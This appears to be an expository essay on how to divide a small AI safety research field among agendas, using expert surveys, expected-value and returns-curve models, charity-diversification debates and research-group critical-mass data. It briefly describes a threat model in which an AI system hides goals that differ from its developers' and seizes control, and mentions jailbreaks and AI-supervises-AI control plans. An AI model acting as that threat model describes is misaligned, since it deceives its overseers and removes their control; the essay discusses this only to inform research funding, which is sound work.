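# Concentrate or diversify: portfolio and explore–exploit reasoning for funding AI safety research

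## The problem of dividing a small research field

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. A handful of people began it in the 2000s, and it grew quickly after 2020. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked on it full time, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The technical side had been growing by about a fifth each year. If the whole field grew at that pace, it would have about 1,300 people in autumn 2026.

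These figures are rough because they count staff at organisations known for AI safety. They miss university researchers who work on the same problems without using the label, and they include some people at institutes that also work on other topics. The teams at AI companies that adjust a model's behaviour after its main training may alone include more than 500 people, and whether their work counts as safety research depends on the definition. But even if the true total is double, the field is small for the number of problems it has taken on.

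Funders, research directors and the researchers themselves have to decide who works on what. They can concentrate most researchers on one problem or line of research, or diversify by dividing them among several. They have to decide early, before the catastrophes they worry about have happened. Even if a safety programme succeeded, the main sign would be the absence of a disaster.

### Threat models and agendas

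A threat model is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the best-known one, misaligned takeover, developers build a highly capable system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. The system hides the difference and seizes control, because control would help it reach almost any goal. Misuse can happen without a misaligned system, when people use AI to design a biological weapon, for example, or to run cyberattacks they couldn't have run before.

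Two other threat models are more political. In a concentration of power, a small group that owns the strongest AI systems gains wealth and authority that nobody can take back. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces human labour and judgement until people lose their influence over the economy and the state, without anyone seizing power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relays the argument that people can now check institutions by withdrawing their labour or voting, but that these checks may weaken once institutions no longer need people to function.

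A research agenda is a line of research with its own methods and account of how it would reduce a risk. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, partly in the hope that auditors could then find a deceptive model before a company releases it.

The Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety, covered about 70 research agendas in the year to November 2025, according to its *Methodology*. They range from monitoring a model's written reasoning to developing mathematical theories of what an agent is. If 600 technical researchers were divided evenly among 70 agendas, each agenda would have fewer than nine people, but the actual division is uneven.

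The count of 70 depends on judgement, since the compilers split some agendas and merged others as they went, and a paper or person can belong to several. They spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of them. They used only public information and left out misuse and policy, so the count covers only technical agendas with visible output.

A single research agenda can address more than one threat model. Adversarial robustness research, for example, tries to build models that hold up against inputs designed to fool them. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, Adam Gleave explains how this work bears on misaligned takeover. Many plans for controlling strong systems rely on one AI model supervising another, and such a plan fails if the supervised model can exploit weaknesses in its supervisor. The same research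 makes it harder for a person to "jailbreak" a chatbot, or get past its safeguards, to obtain help with a weapon. A funder could therefore concentrate on one agenda and still cover two threat models.

Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on the model itself can reduce many risks at once, because one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Making chatbots harder to jailbreak will not prevent a concentration of power, however, and they assign the risks that arise from market structure and the distribution of wealth to competition policy and labour protection.

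### What one more researcher adds

The usual way to compare agendas is by expected value, the average of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. As an invented example, suppose misaligned takeover has a 10 percent chance and one agenda would cut that chance by a twentieth. That agenda would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points (10 × 0.05). Suppose a catastrophe from misuse has a 4 percent chance and another agenda would cut that chance by a fifth. This second agenda would reduce the risk by 0.8 points (4 × 0.2), so it is the better choice even though it addresses the less likely threat.

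A funder with one more salary to pay needs to know the marginal return, which is what one more researcher or dollar adds given what an agenda already has. If the first ten people on an agenda remove 0.5 points of risk and the next ten remove 0.1, the average over all twenty is 0.03 points each. But the second ten remove only 0.01 points each, and this is the figure to compare with what a researcher would add elsewhere.

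Both calculations depend on probabilities. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe in the example is 2 percent rather than 4, the second agenda is worth 0.4 points and the ranking reverses. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past claims, but there is no record of past misaligned takeovers to consult. Misaligned takeover is therefore a fair example of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes.

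### How far experts disagree

Surveys give some idea of the size of the disagreement. The largest recent one on threats is by Saeri and colleagues, who used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds, and 214 completed all three.

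When the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, no risk came near a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent, so the leading risk received only about twice the share expected by chance.

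Severity ratings did not separate the leading risks either, as three of them tied at 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts also estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carry on as they are. The average estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0 percent for power centralization. The 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization, 12.1 to 24.8 percent, contains the other two averages.

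Individual experts' estimates varied widely around these averages. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and power centralization. The averages may also be too high, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but their threshold of 800 million deaths was far stricter, so the figures are not directly comparable.

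These experts may disagree more about what they expect to happen than about what they want. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the points on which people diverge in debates about existential risk from AI. Forecasts made up 25 percent of the divergences but only 11 percent of all premises, while causal claims made up 37 percent of the divergences and 29 percent of all premises. Value judgements accounted for 16 percent of the divergences, about the same as their share of all premises. This is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle settle a forecast. But it may do so only when the forecast date arrives, which is late for someone choosing where to send researchers now.

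Saeri and colleagues ranked threats rather than research, and did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the funder's question of which research to support. Its eight-person team, including three people who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Respondents scored each of these from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving its core problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress). The tractability question roughly measures marginal return.

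The scores for importance and tractability sometimes differed widely. Access control and interface hardening, a branch of security engineering, received 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored well on both, with 4.67 and 4.22. Six of the ten areas with the highest combined scores concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work on why neural networks learn as they do came near the bottom. The two-year limit partly explains this, because it penalises slow research.

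Respondents agreed about some research areas and disagreed widely about others. The sixteen people who rated work on detecting hidden capabilities gave similar scores, with an average variance of 0.29. Among the twelve who rated building verifiable and robust AI architectures, the average variance was 2.80, which on a five-point scale means that many of them gave scores near opposite ends. Within interpretability, respondents largely agreed on the value of testing and applying its methods (variance 0.44) but split over feature and circuit analysis, the close study of a network's internal parts (variance 2.56).

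A funder can put only limited weight on these rankings. Only 53 people took part, about one in ten of those invited, and the top-ranked area, forecasting which capabilities will emerge as models grow, got its perfect 5 for importance from only three raters. O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by multiplying the two scores. This treats a 4 as worth exactly twice a 2, which a scale of agreement cannot establish. They collected the answers between December 2024 and March 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. They also dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including methods for mitigating the concentration of power through AI. Concentration of power is the second most common worry in the Delphi study.

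The disagreement dates back at least to McLean's interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of misaligned takeover to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, though not all of the others addressed it. When McLean asked which research would reduce existential risk most, six named mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it, while four favoured "black box" evaluations, which test a model by its outward behaviour. He chose his interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, so the interviews are evidence that the split existed but not of how large it was.

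*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is also evidence of agreement. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers, along with representatives of governments and civil society, shaped it through several rounds of comment. Its drafters aimed to record points of broad consensus, so it is poor evidence of how much researchers disagree. People can also agree that every item on a list deserves attention and still disagree about where the next hundred researchers should go. O'Brien and colleagues made a related point about the 2025 edition, which did not rank its research directions.

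### Why researchers may be scarcer than money

Funding produces research only if there are people able to do it. Many talented junior people want to enter AI safety, but technical organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise them, and each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number well. A large grant does not remove this limit quickly. Among respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the most common length of experience in one's main field was five to ten years.

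Money and talent are partly linked, however. Of the 31 respondents who favoured the top-ranked work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. Higher salaries may draw experienced people from elsewhere in machine learning, even if new ones cannot be trained in a year.

If experience is the scarcer resource, a wrong allocation wastes more than the grant money. When a senior researcher supervises four juniors for two years on an agenda that proves worthless, the field loses ten person-years of work, and the juniors finish their training in methods that nobody needs. Twenty such teams would take up 100 people, or a sixth of the technical researchers counted in 2025. The loss is smaller where skills carry over. Someone who has learned to run careful experiments on language models can probably move between several agendas,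 while a theorist whose training fits one research programme has more to learn before switching.

### The two positions

The argument for concentration is that experienced people and time are both scarce, so each researcher should work where one more person would reduce risk the most. Spreading people thinly may also leave every group too small to work well. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, reasoned similarly about her own field. She thought that black box evaluations, where researchers were already making progress, might provide up to 85 percent of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it after a breakthrough, but doubted that there was time to wait for one.

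The argument for diversification starts from the fact that a ranking of agendas is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, and informed people disagree about those forecasts. Daniel Filan recalled in another of the interviews that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and now expect it to resemble a language model. If a field puts everyone on its best guess and the guess is wrong, it will have nobody trained for the alternative and will need years to train people. Having a few researchers work on each neglected problem takes little away from the leading agenda, and they may contribute more that way than as the hundredth or two-hundredth person on the leading agenda.

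## When expected value favours one agenda and when it favours several

The hundredth researcher on a leading agenda may add less than the first on a neglected one, depending on how quickly marginal returns fall as an agenda grows. A funder maximising expected value should put nearly everyone on the leading agenda if returns fall slowly, but spread people across several agendas if they fall quickly.

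### The equal-marginal-returns rule

Suppose a funder has N researchers to divide among several threat models, each with one agenda that addresses it. Each threat model i has a weight wᵢ, which is its probability multiplied by its stakes (how bad the catastrophe would be). The funder assigns xᵢ researchers to it, and f(x) is the share of a risk that x researchers would remove. The funder has to choose numbers that add up to N and make this sum as large as possible:

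w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + … + wₙf(xₙ)

One more researcher on threat model i adds roughly wᵢf′(xᵢ), the marginal return, where f′ is the slope of f. If the marginal return is 3 units on the first threat model and 2 on the second, the funder gains about 1 unit by moving someone from the second to the first. As people move, the marginal return on the first falls and the marginal return on the second rises, until the two are equal and no further move helps. In the best division, marginal returns are therefore equal across all threat models that anyone works on. A threat model gets nobody if even its first researcher would add less than this common value.

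This reasoning assumes that marginal returns never rise as an agenda grows. If one researcher achieves little but a team of ten achieves a lot, a funder who moves people one at a time can miss the best way to divide them among agendas.

### How the returns curve changes the answer

Suppose 100 researchers can be divided among three threat models with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If returns are linear, each researcher added to a threat model contributes as much as the one before, so the marginal return stays highest on the first threat model and all 100 should work on it. The same would be true if the weights were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

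With square-root returns, an agenda needs four times as many people to achieve twice as much. The slope is proportional to 1/√x, so the rule requires wᵢ/√xᵢ to be equal across the three agendas, which makes each xᵢ proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, so the agendas get about 81, 14 and 5 researchers.

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of researchers on an agenda adds the same amount. The slope is proportional to 1/x, so the best allocation makes wᵢ/xᵢ equal across agendas. It therefore divides the researchers in proportion to the weights, into 60, 25 and 15.

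| Returns curve | f(x) grows with | Each agenda's share grows with | Division of 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | (largest weight takes all) | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Slowly diminishing | x^0.75 | w⁴ | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| Square-root | √x | w² | 81 / 14 / 5 |
| Logarithmic | ln x | w | 60 / 25 / 15 |

A funder who guesses the wrong returns curve can lose by diversifying as well as by concentrating, so diversification is not automatically the cautious choice. If returns follow a square root, putting all 100 people on the likeliest threat achieves about 90 percent of the best possible total, while an even three-way split achieves about 87 percent. If returns are linear, the 60/25/15 split achieves only 74 percent of what concentration would.

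Uncertainty by itself does not favour diversification either. The formula uses only the product of probability and stakes, so a 25 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same weight as a certain disaster that kills 250,000. A funder who knew that three disasters were coming, with sizes in the ratio 60 to 25 to 15, would divide the researchers exactly as if the disasters were uncertain and their expected harms were in that ratio. If a weight is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, the funder can use the average, 0.6. Uncertainty matters more when the funder can learn something and change course, or when nobody can state probabilities. In a one-off choice with stated probabilities, how far to spread the researchers depends on the weights and the shape of the curve.

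The plain logarithmic curve is unrealistic near zero, where its slope grows without limit, so the rule assigns researchers to every threat model, however unlikely. A better version counts the work others have already done. If each problem has had k researchers' worth, returns follow ln(k + x). With k at 20, the best division of 100 new researchers is 76/20/4, and with k at 50 it is about 91/9/0. Once k passes about 71, all 100 should go to the most likely threat. Diminishing returns justify spreading only when the new resources are large compared with existing work.

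Existing work may also be unevenly spread. Suppose a field has 90 people on the likeliest threat and five on each of the other two, and a funder can add ten more. Under logarithmic returns, the next person would add 0.60/90, or about 0.007, on the first threat, against 0.05 on the second and 0.03 on the third. All ten should go to the two less likely threats, with seven or eight on the second and the rest on the third.

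### The comparison with financial portfolios

People who favour diversification often draw an analogy to finance, where investors avoid putting all their savings into one company. In 2022, AI safety researchers publicly debated whether this reasoning applies to their field. One side held that a field that puts everything into the option with the highest expected value fails if that option fails. The other side called the analogy a mistake.

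Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible outcomes around their average. Losing half of one's savings usually hurts more than gaining the same sum helps, so many people accept a lower average return for a narrower spread. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the probability of human extinction. Suppose two agendas each have an independent 50 percent chance of cutting that probability from 10 percent to 8 percent, and otherwise have no effect. If everyone works on one agenda, the risk is equally likely to end up at 8 or 10 percent, so the overall risk is 9 percent. If half the researchers work on each and returns are linear, the risk ends up at 8, 9 or 10 percent, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The overall risk is still 9 percent, so splitting the researchers narrows the spread without changing humanity's chance of survival.

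The critic was right about variance. The two main remaining considerations are how much each extra person adds to an agenda and comparative advantage, since a researcher may be far more productive on one agenda than on any other. The critic expected marginal returns to rise and then diminish, but was unsure where they start to diminish because AI safety is so small compared with machine learning as a whole. The critic also suggested that safety work might help only once it is fully mature, in which case everyone should work on the most likely path to human-level AI. But on balance, the critic thought a diverse portfolio was probably right because the field would learn from it.

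The advocates of diversification had better arguments than the one from finance. They distinguished between what is best for an individual and what is best for a field. One researcher can specialise in the most promising agenda without much affecting how much the next person to join it would add. But if hundreds of researchers hold similar views and each picks the agenda that looks best, they crowd into a few areas and drive down marginal returns. The equal-marginal-returns rule also implies that such crowding is a problem.

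They also argued that safety depends on factors that multiply. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe takes both a technical method that works and a company willing to use it, and that each of 100 researchers adds one percentage point to the chance of whichever part they work on. If all 100 work on the method, it will certainly exist, but no company will use it. An even split gives a 25 percent chance of success (0.5 × 0.5), so splitting is better even though returns on each part are linear. This argument applies to parts of one plan that depend on each other. It applies much less to separate threat models, because work against misuse is still useful if nobody works on misaligned takeover. Humanity does have to survive both threats, but if the risks are independent and equal to 10 and 4 percent, the combined risk is 13.6 percent, close to the 14 percent given by adding them.

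Their historical example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A few early safety researchers thought it was the most promising route to general AI, and until shortly before 2022 the field spent a very large share of its resources on it. The field even encouraged people working on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to use reinforcement learning settings because these were more general. Meanwhile, the wider machine learning community paid more attention to deep learning, which by 2022 looked at least as promising. If the safety field had started on deep learning earlier, it might have had more tractable problems and a larger community.

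This is reasonable evidence that early forecasts can be wrong and that a small field can share the same wrong one. The gain from diversifying would have come from high marginal returns on a neglected subject and from what people learned there, so the case does not support the comparison with finance. With square-root returns, a field that gave reinforcement learning a weight of 0.7 and deep learning 0.3 would still have put about 15 of every 100 researchers on deep learning. But a single case picked in hindsight cannot show how often the leading agenda fails. AI companies now also rely on reinforcement learning to train their strongest language models, so some of the early work may be worth more than it seemed in 2022.

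### Small donors and large donors

A small donor's gift barely changes marginal returns, so the linear case applies to it almost exactly. *Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997) argues that people who care about the recipients should give everything to the cause they think worthiest. Suppose a donor prefers CARE, a charity that fights hunger, to the American Cancer Society. The donor would not normally switch on hearing that a stranger had just given CARE $100. The donor's own first $100 has the same effect on CARE, so it is no reason to switch either.

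A column quoted in the blog post *Charitable Diversity* (2007) explains why charitable giving differs from other spending. Buying Microsoft shares makes substantial progress towards adding technology stocks to a portfolio, so the investor can move on to other goals, but a small gift makes no comparable progress against world hunger.

If three charities have marginal returns a, b and c, small gifts of Δx, Δy and Δz add about aΔx + bΔy + cΔz to the total good. With a fixed budget, this sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest marginal return.

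The gift size at which giving everything to one recipient stops being best depends on the recipient's budget and its lead over the next best option. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the best charity does 1 percent more good per dollar than the runner-up. If its budget is $10 million, a donor can give it $100,000 before an additional dollar does equal good at either charity. If its budget is $500,000, that point comes after $5,000. The limit is far higher for the most important cause in the world. According to a passage on Econlib (2008), only someone extremely wealthy and extremely generous could turn it into the second most important.

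A large donor can easily give a small charity as much money as it can use well. Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, points out that the charity with the best use for a first dollar may not have the best use for another after receiving $100,000. The Ethical Economist, a blog that advises most donors against diversifying, makes an exception for anyone who can fill a charity's budget. Many AI safety organisations are small enough for this exception to matter. A $2 million grant would be a tiny share of global health funding, but it might double the budget of a research group with eight or ten staff. Unlike someone giving $500, a foundation that supports such groups will often run out of good uses for money at its first choice.

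In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, the journalist Felix Salmon rejected the assumption that a person's charitable budget is fixed. He gave to public radio although he thought starving children more deserving, and he saw this money as competing with rent and coffee as much as with other gifts. He added that most people find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. He also imagined giving $1,000 to cancer research in January and then learning of a terrible earthquake in Honduras, in which case a strictly fixed budget would leave nothing for the victims.

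These points are fair for households, which can give more when a new appeal moves them, but weaker for a foundation with a set annual budget. The earthquake example also fits Landsburg's rule, because new information has changed the ranking and any further money should go to Honduras. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* likewise lists new evidence as one reason for a donor to change recipients. It adds that even risk-neutral donors may become demoralised if they learn that their gifts achieved little.

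Many people split their gifts even when it costs the recipients money. Clair Null asked 200 real donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities. The charities received matching funds, sometimes at different rates, so donors could raise the total by giving where the rate was highest. Most still gave to several development charities with similar missions, and donors gave up matching funds worth 25 percent of their gifts. Two-thirds of those who split did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and most of the others wanted to avoid risk.

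Some philosophers think that avoiding risk can be a good reason to split funding. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers a donor with $200 and two charities, where each $100 does 1 or 2 units of good depending on the charity's effectiveness. If each charity independently has a 50% chance of being the more effective kind, giving all the money to one yields 2 or 4 units and splitting it evenly yields 2, 3 or 4, with an average of 3 in both cases.

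Buchak argues that a rational donor may give more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a donor weights each improvement over the worst outcome by the square of its probability. Giving everything to one charity is then worth 2.5 (2 + 0.5² × 2), and splitting is worth 2.625 (2 + 0.75² + 0.25²). Buchak argues that an aversion to unknown probabilities can also justify splitting.

In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. In *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...* (2015), he had argued that giving to one recipient is best in a one-off choice. Even if Buchak is right about risk, the outcomes that matter to an altruist depend on everyone's combined gifts. A donor who supplies a thousandth of a field's money need not support every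 agenda, because other people's grants already spread the risk.

### Why returns to research may be logarithmic

The case for spreading a field's researchers therefore depends on how fast returns diminish, which nobody has measured directly for AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that logarithmic returns are a good default. The argument in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts with a single problem that takes D units of work to solve, where any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. The essay's rough test for this uncertainty is that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 units, should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing D.

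A simple way to represent this ignorance is to assume that each tenfold range between a lower limit a and an upper limit b is equally likely to contain the amount of work the problem requires. The chance of solving the problem with z units of work is then ln(z/a) divided by ln(b/a). If the limits are 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, every tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points and every doubling adds about 7.5. Judged before any work is done, the hundredth researcher-year adds about 0.11 points and the thousandth about 0.011. The problem is solved at one specific amount of work, so returns diminish smoothly only because we don't know what that amount is.

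If researchers have already spent z units without success, D must be larger than z, and the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes 1/(z ln(b/z)). In the same example, this chance is about 0.14 percent after 100 researcher-years and 0.02 percent after 1,000, so it falls more slowly than before. It starts to rise past about 37,000 researcher-years, but only because the example assumes a solution by 100,000, and many problems have no such guarantee.

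The curve also fails in other cases. A problem may include a long routine task that nobody can skip, so success is impossible until that work is done. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to work, so success becomes much more likely around the level of effort that method needs. If the problem may have no solution, the funder has to multiply the whole curve by the chance that it has one. Failure is also hard to interpret. In the formal model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), it may mean that the approach is wrong or that the problem is hard. A solver may therefore do well to return to an abandoned approach, which never happens in the model when the difficulty is known.

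Diminishing returns also affect how a funder should weigh possible dates for a catastrophe. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and equally bad, but the field will have done 2,000 researcher-years of work before it needs a solution in one and 20,000 in the other. Under the curve as seen from the start, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the early scenario. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) concluded more generally that early scenarios deserve more work than their likelihood and impact alone would suggest.

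Cotton-Barratt then extended the argument from one problem to a field with many. He assumed that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty takes ten times the work of the last but contains about the same number of problems and yields about the same benefit. Total benefit then grows with the logarithm of total work. The result is roughly the same if researchers can identify the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work and start with those.

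Logarithmic returns are a worse fit if researchers know nothing and work on every problem equally in parallel. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have fallen by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, they fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubted that the slower decline would appear in most real fields, where new work tends to raise more questions than it answers.

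The third assumption is weak for AI safety, where one discovery might account for much of the field's value. Some useful work also does not have logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away rubbish, where cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Running an established safety test on each new AI model is probably similar.

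Funders may assume the logarithmic curve without noticing. A common method ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and often defines neglectedness as one divided by the resources already spent. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that, under this definition, total impact must grow logarithmically with spending if importance and tractability stay constant.

Cotton-Barratt supports the curve by citing the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. With such returns, a safety field that grew by a fifth each year would make the same amount of progress every year. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing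 resources, though running out of the easiest discoveries may not be the only cause.

A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt also cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress. But if AI safety still behaves like a new field, the weights in the earlier example would support a division closer to 81/14/5 than to 60/25/15.

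## Critical mass and the danger of spreading researchers too thin

Under both the square-root and logarithmic curves, an agenda's first researcher adds more than any later one. But someone who starts an agenda alone has to build the software, find the data and catch their own mistakes, and may achieve very little until colleagues arrive. Critical mass is the size below which a research group or agenda produces little per person or tends to collapse. If critical mass is large, a field that sends a few researchers to every neglected threat may get almost nothing from most of those researchers.

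### Why returns may rise before they fall

Shared tools are one reason larger teams can do more research per person. Suppose an agenda needs two engineers to maintain the software everyone uses for experiments. That leaves half of a four-person team to do research, but nine-tenths of a 20-person team.

Mentoring and criticism also improve in larger groups. A lone senior researcher can train a few juniors, but the training stops if that person leaves. Two people form one pair who can criticise each other's work, and ten people form 45 pairs. Supporters of large units also argue that they may recruit more easily and have steadier money for risky projects (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019, *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*).

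Some results are useful only once the research agenda is finished. An auditor who can explain half of a model's computations can't rule out that the other half contains a plan to deceive. The first 50 people working on interpretability might reach that halfway point and reduce the risk very little, while the next 50 might reduce it a great deal.

### A worked example with an S-shaped curve

A simple curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again is:

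f(x) = x²/(x² + K²)

Here f(x) is again the share of a risk that x researchers would remove, and K is the number who would remove half of it. If K is 40, ten researchers remove about 6 percent of the risk, 40 remove 50 percent and 120 remove 90 percent. Each new researcher adds more than the last until the agenda has about 23 people, and less after that.

Suppose two threat models are equally likely and have equal stakes, and each has its own research agenda that follows this curve. The score is the expected share of total risk that the field removes, ½f(x₁) + ½f(x₂).

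| Researchers in the field | All on one threat model | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 57 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

With N researchers, concentrating on one threat scores ½N²/(N² + K²), and an even split between both threats scores N²/(N² + 4K²). The scores are equal when N is K√2, or about 57 when K is 40. A smaller field, such as one of 40, does better by concentrating. A larger field does better by splitting, and a field of 120 does much better, because concentrating does nothing about the other threat and so can never score above 0.5.

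When the two threat models have unequal probabilities, it takes more researchers for splitting to become the better choice. With probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, that happens at about 87 researchers, and the best division is then roughly 61 and 26.

On this curve, when all 120 researchers work on one threat, moving one or two of them to the other slightly lowers the score, while moving three raises it above its starting value. A funder who sent one person to a neglected threat as a trial, and saw no benefit, might wrongly conclude that the threat was not worth working on.

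These results depend on K, which nobody has measured for any safety agenda. If K is 40, a field of 600 technical researchers is large enough to cover both threats well. If K is 500, splitting the field becomes the better choice only above about 707 researchers, so a field of 600 should concentrate on one threat for now.

Even a field big enough to split between two agendas can spread itself too thin across many. Suppose 600 researchers divide evenly among 70 equally valuable agendas, each with a K of 40. Each agenda removes about 4 percent of the risk it addresses. If the same researchers worked on only 15 of the agendas, with 40 people on each, each of those 15 would remove half of its risk, and the total risk removed would be about 2.4 times as large.

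### Kenna and Berche's model of research groups

The best-known attempt to measure critical mass comes from two physicists. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, treat a research group as a set of people who interact. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each person contributes a on average and each pair contributes b, the group's total strength is:

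S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

They define quality as strength per person, S/N, which equals a + b(N − 1)/2. Quality therefore rises linearly with group size, even if the new members are no more able than the old ones.

This can't continue forever because a person can work closely with only so many colleagues. Above a size that Kenna and Berche call the upper critical mass, N_c, the group breaks into subgroups and quality rises more slowly or not at all. They also derive a lower critical mass, N_k, by asking where a new researcher would add the most.

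*Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) gives figures for British statistics groups that illustrate the derivation. On a scale from 0 to 100, fitted quality is about 15 + 1.9N in groups of up to about 18 people (N_c) and stays near 51 in larger ones. Total strength is quality multiplied by N, so one more person adds about 15 + 3.8N to a smaller group, which is 34 in a group of five and 72 in a group of 15. One more person adds about 51 to a large group. A new researcher therefore adds more to the smaller group once it has between nine and ten people. This threshold is N_k, and in general N_c = 2N_k.

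Kenna and Berche therefore advise funders to support medium-sized groups, between N_k and N_c, ahead of large ones. According to their model in *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), moving a few people from a large group to a medium one raises total strength, while moving them to a group below N_k lowers it. Where quality levels off above N_c, several groups of at least that size do as well as one giant group with the same total staff. Even if the model is right, it gives no reason to keep enlarging a group beyond N_c.

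The data come from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research that universities submitted in each subject. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a score using England's funding formula, which gave world-leading work seven times as much money as internationally recognised work and gave nothing to work of only national standing. In applied mathematics, the 45 groups ranged from one person to about 80, and the line relating score to group size bends at 12.5 people.

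| Discipline | Groups | Lower critical mass (N_k) | Upper critical mass (N_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19.0 |
| Politics and international studies | 59 | 12.5 ± 2.1 | 25.0 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25.4 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 40.8 |
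| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11.3, 32.5 or 49.1 |

Computer science, probably the closest discipline to technical AI safety, has three candidate values that fit almost equally well. Kenna and Berche think the field combines several subdisciplines with different ways of working. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern there. A funder could therefore use the table to defend a minimum safety group size of either six or 25 people.

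Kenna and Berche describe groups below N_k as vulnerable to extinction, but they did not follow groups over time to see which closed. The smallest chemistry group in their data had ten people, and they infer that smaller ones had already died out, but chemistry departments may always have been large.

### Whether size causes quality

Size and quality could be correlated for other reasons. Good groups attract money and applicants, which makes them grow. Famous universities may have departments that are both larger and better. The panels may also have favoured large groups.

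Kenna and Berche acknowledge all three possibilities. They reply that each would make quality keep rising with size, whereas the data show a bend. They found similar bends in archaeology and European languages, where panels are unlikely to share the habits of physics panels.

This reply is weaker than it looks because universities also hire staff to teach. Reputation might drive growth among small departments, while student numbers drive it among large ones. Quality would then rise with size at first and level off later, even if no one gained anything from having more colleagues.

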